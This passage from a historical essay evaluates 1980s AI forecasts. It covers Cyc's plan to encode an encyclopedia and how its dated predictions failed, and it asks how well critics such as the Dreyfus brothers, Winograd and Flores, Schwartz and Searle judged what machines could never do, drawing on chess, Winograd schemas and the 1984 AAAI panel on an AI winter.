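| Goal | Measure | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every type of article | About 400 articles and 10,000 frames, half of them common sense | Rethink the entire project |
| Enter most of the common sense behind the encyclopedia | New common-sense entries fall from dozens per article to about 0.1 | Find new ways to organise the knowledge, which might otherwise keep growing |
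| Use a large, lightly trained staff | Speed and consistency | Possibly fatal to the project |
| Encode the whole encyclopedia | About 30,000 articles in roughly a decade | Serious replanning |
| Connect Cyc to other AI programs | The other programs perform better | Wait until Cyc is bigger, or build the programs inside it |

The figure of 0.1 was the most informative test, because it depended on whether new articles would eventually need almost no new common-sense knowledge. Lenat and colleagues expected that by the time someone reached the article on panthers, the articles on lions and other subjects would already have supplied nearly everything a reader takes for granted. At 0.1 new entries per article, 30,000 articles would need 3,000 more entries, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article, roughly the project's rate in 1985. The last test was the weakest, because anyone could answer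 a disappointing result by saying that Cyc was not big enough yet.

Most of the 30,000 articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues thought one person could enter a paragraph a day. That makes 30,000 days of work, or 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. The copying stage was due to run from 1988 to 1993, so it would have taken about 30 people, within the 10 to 50 they planned to hire. They called the rate conservative, but the estimate depended almost entirely on it. At a paragraph a week, the same encyclopedia would take 750 person-years.

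### What happened to the forecasts

The team soon changed the goal. Liu's 2025 critical history of the project, *Cyc*, recounts that by the 1990 mid-term report, Lenat had decided to concentrate on what encyclopedias leave out instead of what they state. This was sensible, since common sense is rarely printed, but it gave up a test that anyone could have checked by counting finished articles. From then on, the main milestone was priming the "knowledge pump", the point at which Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading.

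In 1990 Lenat expected to reach that point by 1995 and said the project was on schedule. According to Liu, the team estimated that it had entered about 0.1% of common sense and would need to enter 10% to 50% to get there. To meet the 1995 date, Cyc therefore needed 100 to 500 times as much knowledge within five years.

The team estimated that a finished Cyc would need about a million concepts, partly because several rough calculations gave similar answers. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each to get 900,000. Marvin Minsky multiplied four new concepts an hour by the 200,000 hours before age 21, including hours asleep, to get 800,000. The inputs were so rough that the similarity of the answers was only weak support for the estimate.

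Around 1990 the team also replaced the frames with a richer logical language that could express statements about beliefs, hypothetical situations and exceptions. They divided the knowledge into contexts called *microtheories*, so that "Socrates is alive" could be true in the context of 450 BC and false in the context of 1995. The change was probably necessary, but the staff had to re-enter a lot of knowledge. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Liu also gives a million assertions for around 1990, so the count had hardly grown in five years, although each statement could now express more.

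The dated forecasts that Liu collected did badly:

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A one-volume encyclopedia encoded | About 1995 | The team changed the goal |
| 1990 | Cyc knows enough to learn mainly by reading | 1995 | False |
| 1995 | Cyc learns by itself, by reading and discovery | 2005 | False |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions, about as much as a typical person knows | 2007 | False: about 30 million by the early 2020s |
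| 2001 | Cyc has learned everything that humanity knows | 2011 | False |

Lenat's project passed its 1985 target of 10,000 frames many times over, if a later "concept" is roughly equivalent to a frame. Nobody seems to have published the rate of new common-sense entries per article, so the most informative test set in 1985 has no known result. Lenat formed a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s to continue the work. Three decades after the plan, Davis was still asking Cycorp whether the 400 articles remained a goal and whether it was close to finishing them.

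According to Liu, by the 2020s Cyc contained about 30 million assertions, had cost $200 million and had taken 2,000 person-years of work. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year, at nearly $7 each. The labour was 13 times what Lenat and colleagues had estimated for the encyclopedia, though Cyc had become a different and larger job.

The number of assertions in Cyc is a poor measure of how much common sense it contains. Stating separately that no mouse is a moose, and likewise for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing, would take nearly 50 million assertions. A good knowledge engineer would get the same conclusions from a single rule, that two kinds are separate unless one includes the other. So a smaller knowledge base may contain more common sense than a larger one. OpenCyc, a free version of part of Cyc, had about two million facts in 2012, but Davis describes them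 as mostly statements about which categories things belong to.

### Vaughan Pratt's questions

A better measure is how well the program answers questions. In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited Cyc and drew up a list of everyday questions for evaluating it. This was a rare case of someone outside the project choosing the problems.

Asking Cyc the same questions every few years and publishing the scores would have been very useful, but the visit didn't lead to anything like that. In 2015 Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Liu searched the literature for English sentences that the project had shown Cyc translating into its own language, and found only four. One of them, "A girl is on a white lounge chair", comes from Pratt's account.

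Somebody later put Pratt's list to ChatGPT. *AI humor of the day*, an online discussion among programmers, highlights its answer that San Francisco is not west of New York. A program can be broad and still get simple things wrong. Cyc would be well suited to avoid this mistake, provided that someone had entered the positions of the two cities. But ChatGPT could attempt the whole list, even though nobody had entered the facts needed to answer Pratt's questions.

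### Breadth, hand entry and critical mass

Lenat's forecast combined several claims, and they did not all fail.

The claim that breadth of knowledge matters has held up well, since language models have that breadth and handle far more unforeseen questions than expert systems did. Wolfram (2023), who would never have built Cyc, wholeheartedly agreed in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that a useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. But language models also differ from expert systems in other ways, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

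From about 2007 the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, used Cyc to answer researchers' questions about heart patients. Lenat later said that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already there. These are the builder's own figures, but they suggest that general knowledge written for other purposes was reused, which production rules had made very difficult.

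The claim that people had to enter this breadth by hand was false. Lenat and colleagues wrote in 1985 that somebody must encode the world's knowledge and that "there is no way to finesse this". They considered giving Cyc an electronic encyclopedia but rejected this because AI programs could get practically nothing from raw text. That was true of programs in 1985, but they mistook a limit of the available methods for a fact about how any machine could acquire knowledge.

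They had a respectable reason, which was that writers leave common sense out, so a program seemed unable to learn it by reading. One of Lenat's favourite examples was a pair of sentences saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened. The reader has to infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. But a longer account of Wellington's life will describe things he did after Napoleon's death, and it won't have Napoleon reply to him. A program that learns to predict the next word across an enormous number of such texts improves by picking up what the writers took for granted. Common sense therefore does leave traces in text, but using them took far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1985.

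The third claim, that a critical mass of hand-written knowledge would let Cyc learn by reading, failed by Lenat's own figures. In the early 1990s he put that critical mass at about 10 million facts. By 2015 Cyc had 15 million, and he said the work of preparing it to learn this way was 95% done. By 2021 it had more than 25 million, and people were still checking each new axiom by hand.

Reading English had turned out to be the obstacle. In 1994 the team reported that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 a system that combined several parsing methods with checks against Cyc's knowledge produced correct sentences about half the time. Lenat had always held that reading requires common sense, which people would first have to enter into Cyc by hand. By 2023, after 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc, Lenat and Marcus thought that ChatGPT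 was often better than Cyc at understanding language, even though nobody had given ChatGPT common sense by hand.

Lenat and colleagues also made a weaker claim that has held up better. They argued that "the more we know, the more we can learn", because people take in new things by comparing them with familiar ones. They were right that starting with broad knowledge helps. A language model trained on a wide range of text can often pick up a new task from a few examples, which a model starting from nothing can't do. But they were wrong about where a program could get that knowledge, since the model learned it from the text rather than from entries people wrote by hand.

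The proposal that no new reasoning methods were needed is harder to judge. Searching millions of statements with one general method is very slow, so Cyc's developers kept adding modules that reasoned quickly about particular kinds of problem. Cyc had two specialised forms of reasoning in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2010 the staff had switched off the most general method because the system ran faster without it. Lenat could say that the modules were knowledge too, but if every useful method counts as knowledge, the proposal rules out very little. Somebody clearly had to work out how to use the facts in a reasonable time, as well as write them down.

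All this makes it less likely that brittleness came only from a shortage of rules. It does not help us decide whether the limit came from writing knowledge by hand or from symbolic AI in general, because Cyc was both symbolic and hand-written.

### The case that Lenat and Marcus made

In 2023, the last year of his life, Lenat wrote a paper with Marcus on what language models could learn from Cyc. Their strongest argument is that Cyc can show how it reached an answer. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) similarly criticizes machine learning for being unable to explain its results. A language model can write out reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer, whereas Cyc reaches its answer through the chain of statements it shows.

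MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible instance of insider dealing using an organisation chart that showed two people had sat next to each other years earlier. Cyc had applied a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The rule is usually true, and an investigator who can see that Cyc used it can check whether it was true in this case.

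However, a visible chain of reasoning doesn't show what is missing from it. MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice, and every step towards tetracycline for the cholera patient would have looked reasonable. The chain also begins only after someone has translated the question into Cyc's language. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc suggested formal versions of parts of a typed question, and the user picked the ones that matched what they meant. The design was sensible, but it left the step that was hardest for Cyc to a person.

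Lenat also pointed to Cycorp's commercial survival. The company supported itself for decades without debt, which very few AI companies of its generation managed. Davis accepted that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, but said this is hard to interpret without knowing what they used Cyc for. According to Liu, about half of Cycorp's money before 2010 came from military and intelligence agencies, and the known commercial uses were standard ones, such as searching several databases with one query, which products from companies like Oracle and IBM also do.

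Those sales show that Cyc did work worth paying for, as XCON did, but not that common sense was the reason. To find that out, someone would have to build the same application with and without Cyc's general knowledge and compare the results. Lenat and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 1985, when they said they would judge Cyc by how much it improved other programs.

The last part of the defence is that Cyc could become part of a hybrid system. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* reports that Lenat hoped to combine it with large language models. For example, a language model could suggest statements and Cyc could reject those that contradict its knowledge base. This is plausible because the two have different weaknesses, but the system would have to translate the model's English correctly into Cyc's formal language, and Cyc could only catch errors on subjects it covers. The language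 model would also still do the reading and provide most of the breadth. Such a system might work very well, but that would not make the forecasts of 1985 or 1990 any more accurate.

Other researchers value Cyc mainly for its language. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quotes one whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. This researcher thinks that knowledge bases with a billion facts are now common in industry, but that Cyc can still express more of the range of human thought than any of them. This may well be right, and the language could help people working on other symbolic systems, but a program that can express a thought may still fail to use it at the right moment.

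### What outsiders could not check

Davis explained why Cyc is so difficult to evaluate. An evaluator can easily estimate how many of its statements are true by checking a random sample, and Cyc would probably do very well, since people wrote its statements with care. But brittleness comes from missing knowledge, so it matters more how much of the relevant knowledge Cyc includes, and nobody has a list of all common sense to compare it with.

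Cycorp could have made this easier. Davis wrote that Cycorp's last extensive description of Cyc dated from 1990 and that very few examples of Cyc's reasoning had appeared since. Outsiders found the program hard to use, and even Wolfram, who knew Lenat and admired the project, never managed to use it. Around 2015, as Cycorp turned to commercial work, it removed most of its public documentation, and in 2017 it stopped distributing OpenCyc.

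Nobody outside Cycorp can say how much of Cyc's 30 million assertions is common sense and how much is specialist knowledge about hospitals, banks or terrorist groups, or whether Cyc is much less brittle than MYCIN was, which was Lenat's goal. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", and Davis found that view common even among people who work on representing knowledge. The verdict is harsh but understandable if it is about Lenat's forecasts, which had dates attached. It is much less secure as a verdict on hand-written knowledge, because Cyc may have stalled because it had too few facts, because its reasoning was too slow, or because its language was too hard to use. Each of these explanations would imply a different limit.

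Davis suggested some tests for Cyc, including whether it could spot impossible readings of a text, such as absurd suggestions from Google Translate. Davis added that Cycorp could design its own test if it didn't like that one. According to Liu, as of 2025 Cyc had never taken part in a public benchmark.

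## Claims that computers could never reach expertise or understanding

While Lenat was betting that enough hand-written knowledge would make a program intelligent, several critics argued that no amount of it would. Their case against rules was often strong, but they tended to write "computers" when their evidence was only about rule-following programs. How well most of their claims held up depends on which of the two they meant.

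The best-known critics were two brothers at Berkeley, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, a professor of operations research. They set out their theory of expertise in *Mind over Machine* (1986).

### The Dreyfus brothers' five stages

On the traditional view, a beginner learns from particular cases and gradually works out general rules. The brothers thought that adults who learn a skill from an instructor go the other way, from rules to cases. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, a restatement from about 1997, illustrate five stages with driving and chess:

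| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes to second gear at ten miles an hour | Exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more points |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Recognises a weakened king's side from examples, and attacks it |
| Competent | Weighs speed, road surface and urgency before deciding how to take a bend | Chooses a plan, such as attacking the king, and ignores what doesn't affect it |
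| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake | Sees at once that it is time to attack, then calculates how |
| Expert | Slows down without deciding to | Sees the best move within seconds |

The big change comes after competence. A competent performer has to choose a plan for each situation, and situations differ in too many subtle ways for an instructor to supply rules for choosing. In the brothers' account, people improve further only if they care about the results, because success and failure then change their responses directly, not through a rule. A driver who reacts to a near miss by adopting a rule never to hurry may remain merely competent.

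Stuart Dreyfus once had the international master Julio Kaplan add numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he needed very little conscious calculation, though he was only one player. The test can't rule out that his brain was applying rules unconsciously, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck believed experts did. They compared expertise to tying shoelaces. A child has to think about each step, while an adult has "compiled" the steps and no longer notices them.

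But Feigenbaum and McCorduck had also noticed that when they suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would often agree, then add that anyone who sees enough patients or rocks finds out that it isn't true after all. They worried that knowledge would turn into "ten thousand special cases". The brothers replied that expertise consists of such special cases. By one estimate, a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. Experts who have to state rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, so a program that follows those rules may beat beginners but is "at best competent".

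This argument explains the knowledge acquisition bottleneck rather well, but its conclusion was too strong even for rule-based programs. MYCIN had matched Stanford's specialists in its 1979 test, and DENDRAL performed at an expert level on some families of molecules. Those programs received their facts as a short list of answers or measurements, and specialists could explain much of how they used such facts. The argument works better for driving, where a lot depends on noticing things like a pedestrian who looks distracted.

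### How a limit on rules became a limit on machines

The Dreyfus brothers had gone further two years before the book, in a magazine article called *Mindless Machines* (1984). They wrote that most expertise depends on "unique human qualities that can never be mimicked by ...". They continued, "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts." The first claim covers every machine, while the second covers only programs that use rules extracted from experts. The article gives evidence only about those programs.

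Some of that evidence was also weak. The brothers rightly corrected a television report that PROSPECTOR had discovered a molybdenum deposit. The program had received information about a known field and mapped the undrilled parts of it, mostly correctly, and the metal was too deep to be worth mining. But the brothers then listed PROSPECTOR among the programs that could not rival the experts behind them, although they had just said that nobody had tested it against experts. INTERNIST-1 was a better example, since it had missed more diagnoses than a panel of specialists.

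Their theory also makes it harder to defend the claim that no machine could become an expert. If expertise consists of changes that experience makes in a brain, a machine that experience can change might acquire it too. The brothers recognized this in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), where they wrote that their model had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning implementation in a neural network that learns.

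The Dreyfus brothers also had doubts about neural networks, mainly about how they would treat new cases. They recounted what they called a legend about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the first set of photographs, including ones it had not trained on, but failed on a new set. Somebody then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The training pictures could be sorted correctly by either tanks or shadows. People share a sense of which similarities matter, and the brothers saw no reason to expect a network to share it.

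In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that a network might need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body, a requirement that Brooks argued for on other grounds. By 1992 they were more definite, writing that a network "must" share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to generalise as we do. They found no ground for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the next century, but they saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why networks could not succeed in an isolated field such as chess.

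The Dreyfus brothers therefore thought that rules would never produce expertise, and that neural networks probably wouldn't produce general intelligence by 2100 but might produce narrow experts. *The Black Knight of AI*, a magazine profile, reported a simpler view from Hubert Dreyfus, that computers will never think because scientists will never find rigorous enough rules for how we think. That conclusion follows only if rules are the only way to make a computer think, which the brothers had stopped assuming by 1988.

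Their only forecast with a near date was that by the end of the century researchers would give up trying to build intelligent computers from rules and features. This was roughly right, although work on Cyc continued. The forecast deserves little credit because they made it only about three years before that deadline, when much of the field had already moved on.

### Winograd and Flores on language

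Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed toy blocks in typed English, but by 1986 he had turned against the whole approach. That year he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. They concluded that nobody could build a machine that was intelligent or understood language, and they gave no date by which this might change.

One of Winograd and Flores's arguments was that words get their meaning from a background of shared purposes that nobody can write out in full. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. The questioner looks, can't find any, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless, because the question was about something to drink. Winograd and Flores held that a program works only with what its designers chose to represent, so it cannot take the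 rest of that background into account.

The other argument was about commitment. As Rousse and Scapini (2026) explain in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Winograd and Flores saw an organisation as a network of requests, offers and promises, in which people coordinate by making and keeping commitments. Someone who promises to deliver a report on Friday has to make amends if it doesn't arrive. On this view, a computer that prints the same words has not promised anything.

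The argument about background applies only to programs whose designers decide in advance what to represent. It gives no reason to think that a program couldn't pick up the background in some other way, so the conclusion that computers could never understand mistook a limit of one method for a limit of all computers. The commitment argument covers any machine, but it is about who can be responsible for a statement. A program that couldn't promise anything might still answer every question about water correctly.

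### Schwartz and the growth of search

Some claims about limits came from outside philosophy. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a report called *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence* in 1986. McCarthy disagreed with much of it. In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he wrote that Schwartz saw AI programs as limited mainly by *combinatorial explosion*, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. As McCarthy understood it, Schwartz proposed making progress by picking out sharply defined problems and finding efficient algorithms for them.

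Chess is an example of this explosion. If each position allows about 35 moves, looking three moves ahead for each player means examining 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. McCarthy used chess to argue that programmers could reduce the problem without much mathematics. In 1956 he had devised an early form of the *alpha-beta* method. Suppose a program has found one move that is sure to get at least a draw. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that would make it lose. It can drop the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies, because it already has a better one. If the program usually tries the best moves first, the number of final positions it must examine falls to about the square root of the original number, which here is 35³, or about 43,000.

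The growth is still exponential, but a program can now look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of work. Schwartz's claim is correct for blind search but much weaker for a program with good ways of deciding what to ignore. McCarthy thought the main obstacle was that programs could not express what people know, however fast they ran.

Schwartz did not turn this into a limit on every machine. In *The New Connectionism* (1988), Schwartz described it as broadly accepted that the mind is the information-processing of a physical brain. On that view, the brain is a physical system that thinks, so the remaining obstacles to building another are practical. Schwartz put the brain at about 100 billion neurons and 1,000 trillion connections between them, give or take a factor of 100. These numbers are intimidating for anyone planning to copy a brain, but programs turned out not to need them.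 GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could already write fluent English, had 175 billion adjustable weights. Schwartz's lowest figure for the brain's connections is more than 50 times that, though a weight and a living connection are not quite comparable.

### Chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) disputed the belief that programmers could reproduce any kind of thinking by extending their early successes. He pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, although the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. People often say Dreyfus claimed that a computer could never play good chess, but he was describing the programs that existed in 1965.

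But Dreyfus also gave a reason for the chess programs' weakness. He argued that a good player senses which part of the board matters and only then counts out moves, whereas a program could only count. In a hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert objected that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine a working algorithm as evidence that none could exist. His objection describes the weak step in many claims that AI has a fixed limit.

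In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus at chess. The game showed that a program could reach amateur level with hand-written hints about which moves to examine, and without anything much like a human sense of the board. It did not refute Dreyfus's remark, which was about the programs of 1965, and the ten years in Simon's prediction passed without a computer becoming champion.

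The brothers' 1984 article relied partly on David Levy, an international master who had bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet, and in 1984 he beat the reigning computer champion 4–0. Afterwards he said that a program beating the human world champion was much further off than he had thought, and that most programmers were "working on the wrong lines" and should study how masters think. Five years later the program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0. In 1997 its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

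Grandmasters helped decide what Deep Blue should look for in a position, so it surpassed the experts whose knowledge it used. The brothers' sentence about rules is therefore false as written. Their defenders can rightly answer that the knowledge would have achieved little without the search, but the sentence was not limited to programs that rely on rules alone. Something similar had already happened in checkers. The article used Arthur Samuel's checkers program, still not a champion after 35 years, to suggest the limits of expert systems. Another program, Chinook, won the world title in 1994 with hand-written knowledge, deep search and a huge table of endgames.

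None of this contradicts their account of how people play, although that account also has critics. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objected that chess experts search extensively when they need to. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, replied that this point was already in *Mind over Machine*. In the book, a master who senses an opportunity "puts calculation in the service of intuition" by examining a line of moves and then judging the resulting position by feel.

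AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, works rather like that. One neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search checks the suggestions. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined about 60 million. In 2024 researchers at the same company built a network that chose moves without search, using only the current position, and it played fast online games at grandmaster level. This is close to what Stuart Dreyfus asked of Kaplan, although the network's training still relied on search because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

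The brothers were right that a network might master chess, but wrong about how it would learn. In 1992 they thought a network would first need something like a beginner's concepts, and should learn from massive experience "then, and only then". AlphaZero started without such concepts. It was given the rules of the game, made random moves at first, and learned by playing against itself. The five stages may describe how adults learn from a teacher, but a machine can reach the fifth, expertise, without going through the first four.

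Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although driving, the brothers' other favourite example, is not an isolated game. The taxis use networks that learned from examples to predict what pedestrians will do. The brothers were describing how people learn when they said that examples could teach this and no list of facts could, but learning from examples also worked for machines.

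### Ambiguous sentences

Hubert Dreyfus's claims about computers and language were more qualified than his reputation suggests. In an essay on talking to computers in ordinary English, he wrote that this was "not in principle impossible", but that there were good reasons to doubt current techniques would ever achieve it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed with him about the difficulty. One of their examples was "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York". Grammar allows either the speaker or the statue to be flying. To choose, a reader has to know how big the statue is, what aeroplanes carry and how far away people can see things. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence is "She smashed it", "it" means the window. They also cited metaphors from that morning's *Wall Street Journal*, in which a legal "battle" was pushing an oil company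 to the "brink". They estimated that a writer can assume readers know perhaps a few million things about the world.

Lenat and Dreyfus both thought that language depends on an enormous unstated background. Lenat proposed to write it down, while Dreyfus thought that nobody could. For about 25 years, neither had a good test of his view.

Hector Levesque's test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, is named after a pair of sentences that Winograd published in the early 1970s. In one, city councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes whether "they" refers to the councillors or the demonstrators. Every question in the challenge has a twin like this, so a program that always picks the first person mentioned, or the more common word, gets one of each pair wrong and scores 50%. The designers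 also tried to avoid questions that a program could answer from words that often occur together.

A 2016 contest offered $25,000 for reaching 90%, but the best program got 58%. Two years later, a pair of Google researchers tried a much simpler method, replacing the pronoun with each candidate and using language models to calculate which version was more probable. For Levesque's example of the trophy and the suitcase, the models compared "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big". This method got about 64%. In 2019, a larger model trained on some 40,000 similar questions passed 90%.

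The practice questions came from WinoGrande, a bigger and harder set whose makers had filtered out questions with word associations that gave away the answer. The best model of 2019 scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people, so some of the success on the original test had probably come from such associations. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Nobody now uses sentences like these to find the limits of the best models. By 2026, as Rousse and Scapini note, AI systems were drafting legal documents and writing software on a massive scale. Both jobs involve working out what a person meant by an incomplete request, the kind of inference the eggplant answer got wrong.

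Language models contradict the brothers' strongest claim about networks, that a network must resemble a brain in size, structure and upbringing to generalise as people do. These models have no body and are built very differently from a brain. A defender could reasonably say that learning from billions of pages of human writing is a kind of socialisation, but this defence gives up the requirements about size and structure. Better data and testing can reduce the fault described in the tank story, though networks do still sometimes learn a shortcut that happens to work on their training data. The brothers also worried that separately trained networks would agree on old cases and differ completely on new ones, but large networks trained on similar data usually agree on most new cases too.

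### Later verdicts on Dreyfus

In *Embedded or embodied*, a review of a later edition of Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*, Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's predictions but found three essential faults in his theory. At that time, no program outside games had done much to contradict the predictions.

Muehlhauser had heard conflicting accounts of Dreyfus and expected to side with his critics. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons", and impressive in hindsight. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded, and that those who did often misrepresented the report. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2014 examined five famous AI predictions, also viewed Dreyfus favourably. Muehlhauser counts them among the writers who thought Dreyfus was right on many points but sometimes overstated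 his case and took an unhelpful tone.

These verdicts depend on a charitable reading of one phrase. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser argues that other passages show Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time, and notes that other people then used the phrase in the same narrow way. This is probably the fair reading of what Dreyfus wrote in 1965. It is harder to apply to the 1984 article, which uses the words "never" and "a machine", because the Dreyfus brothers had by then had almost twenty years to notice the ambiguity.

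Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed doubts similar to Dreyfus's but was clearer about which computers he meant. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon complained that people did not distinguish between the computers they had, the ones they were experimenting with and the ones of later generations. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a job anyone could easily describe, and this is a fair description of a neural network. Because Shannon limited his doubts to existing computers, readers have not had to interpret them charitably.

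Muehlhauser admits he can't know whether he would have found Dreyfus convincing without 50 years of hindsight. Both verdicts also predate large language models and concern Dreyfus's case against 1960s programs, so they aren't evidence that the brothers' later doubts about neural networks were equally sound.

### Passing a test and understanding

One reply to all these results is that a program may pass every test and still understand nothing. The best-known version is the *Chinese room*, which John Searle, also a Berkeley philosopher, described in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He concluded that a computer running such a program wouldn't understand Chinese either. A common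 objection is that the person is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand.

Whoever is right, Searle assumes that the answers are perfect. His argument therefore implies no failure on any test, and no test result can count against it. Such a claim is legitimate, but nobody can use it to forecast what machines will be unable to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* similarly separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether they can reach or pass the human level.

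It is a mistake to switch from a claim about what programs can do to a claim about what they understand when the evidence changes. Someone who said in 1986 that a program couldn't follow an ordinary conversation because it didn't understand was making a forecast about what programs could do. If that person now says that the program follows the conversation without understanding it, the new claim may be true, but the forecast was still wrong.

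Winograd and Flores's point about commitment has lasted better than their point about background. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay, so the obligation created by the chatbot's words fell on the company. This fits what Winograd and Flores said, but it depends on law and custom rather than on what the program can do, and a legislature could change it without any change to the program.

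Rousse and Scapini, the brothers' successors, now put their case in similar terms. They accept that AI lets novices produce expert-level work without years of practice, but argue that people must still judge the work and answer for it, and that these tasks "should not be turned over to the machines". This is advice about what people ought to do, and much of it would still make sense if machines had excellent judgement. Rousse and Scapini also still claim that people supply judgement "in ways no algorithm can automate". It is not yet clear what result would refute this claim, since they define good judgement partly as being committed.

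### Which claims held

| Claim | For hand-written rules | For machines in general |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot equal the best experts | Held for chess without deep search and for driving, but not for some narrow technical jobs | False for chess |
| They cannot grasp the background that ordinary language relies on | Held so far | False, if grasping it means answering correctly |
| Search grows too fast for them | Held for blind search | False as a general limit |
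| They need a humanlike brain and body to generalise as people do | Does not apply | False for much of written language, open for physical skills |
| They cannot make commitments or truly understand | Not testable by performance | Not testable by performance |

The claim that rules couldn't handle language deserves the verdict "held so far" because nobody has proved it, and Cyc's troubles don't settle the question. Language models have removed most of the incentive to find out whether rules could.

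The open question about physical skills is the most likely to be answered. Rousse and Scapini observe that, for now, AI is putting less pressure on craftspeople than on people who work at a computer. They describe an experienced nurse who notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour before the monitors register it. If a robot learned to do this on an ordinary ward, that would show that a machine can have the skill. If robots still can't do it after many years of serious effort, that would be some evidence for the brothers' view of the body.

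## The downturn of the late 1980s and the low expectations that followed

The Dreyfus brothers' doubts had little effect on AI's budgets. Many AI researchers worried more about their own customers, who had heard a lot of promises. At its annual conference in 1984, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on whether disappointment would ruin the field, and McDermott and colleagues published the discussion the next year. The speakers made several forecasts, and events soon tested most of them.

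### What the 1984 panel expected

Drew McDermott, a Yale AI researcher who organised the panel, began by describing a worst case for 1989. DARPA's driverless vehicle would fail, Japan would abandon its Fifth Generation project, every start-up would go out of business, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". McDermott thought neither this nor a milder version was very likely.

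Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the trouble to come from big business. Companies such as Exxon, Xerox and Texas Instruments were starting AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers, and many of the people they hired had done little more than read a textbook. Schank thought that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

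Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer. In an earlier job with the navy, he had looked at nearly every computer project in his command. All of them had run into trouble, but the government kept buying because some succeeded. He expected a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and the expert system companies fairly soon, but he thought government funding would hold up and probably grow.

John McDermott, XCON's designer, doubted that disappointment would reduce support for AI research at all. Customers might find that a program did less than they had hoped, took longer to build or sometimes made mistakes. He thought they would learn from this and keep whatever was useful.

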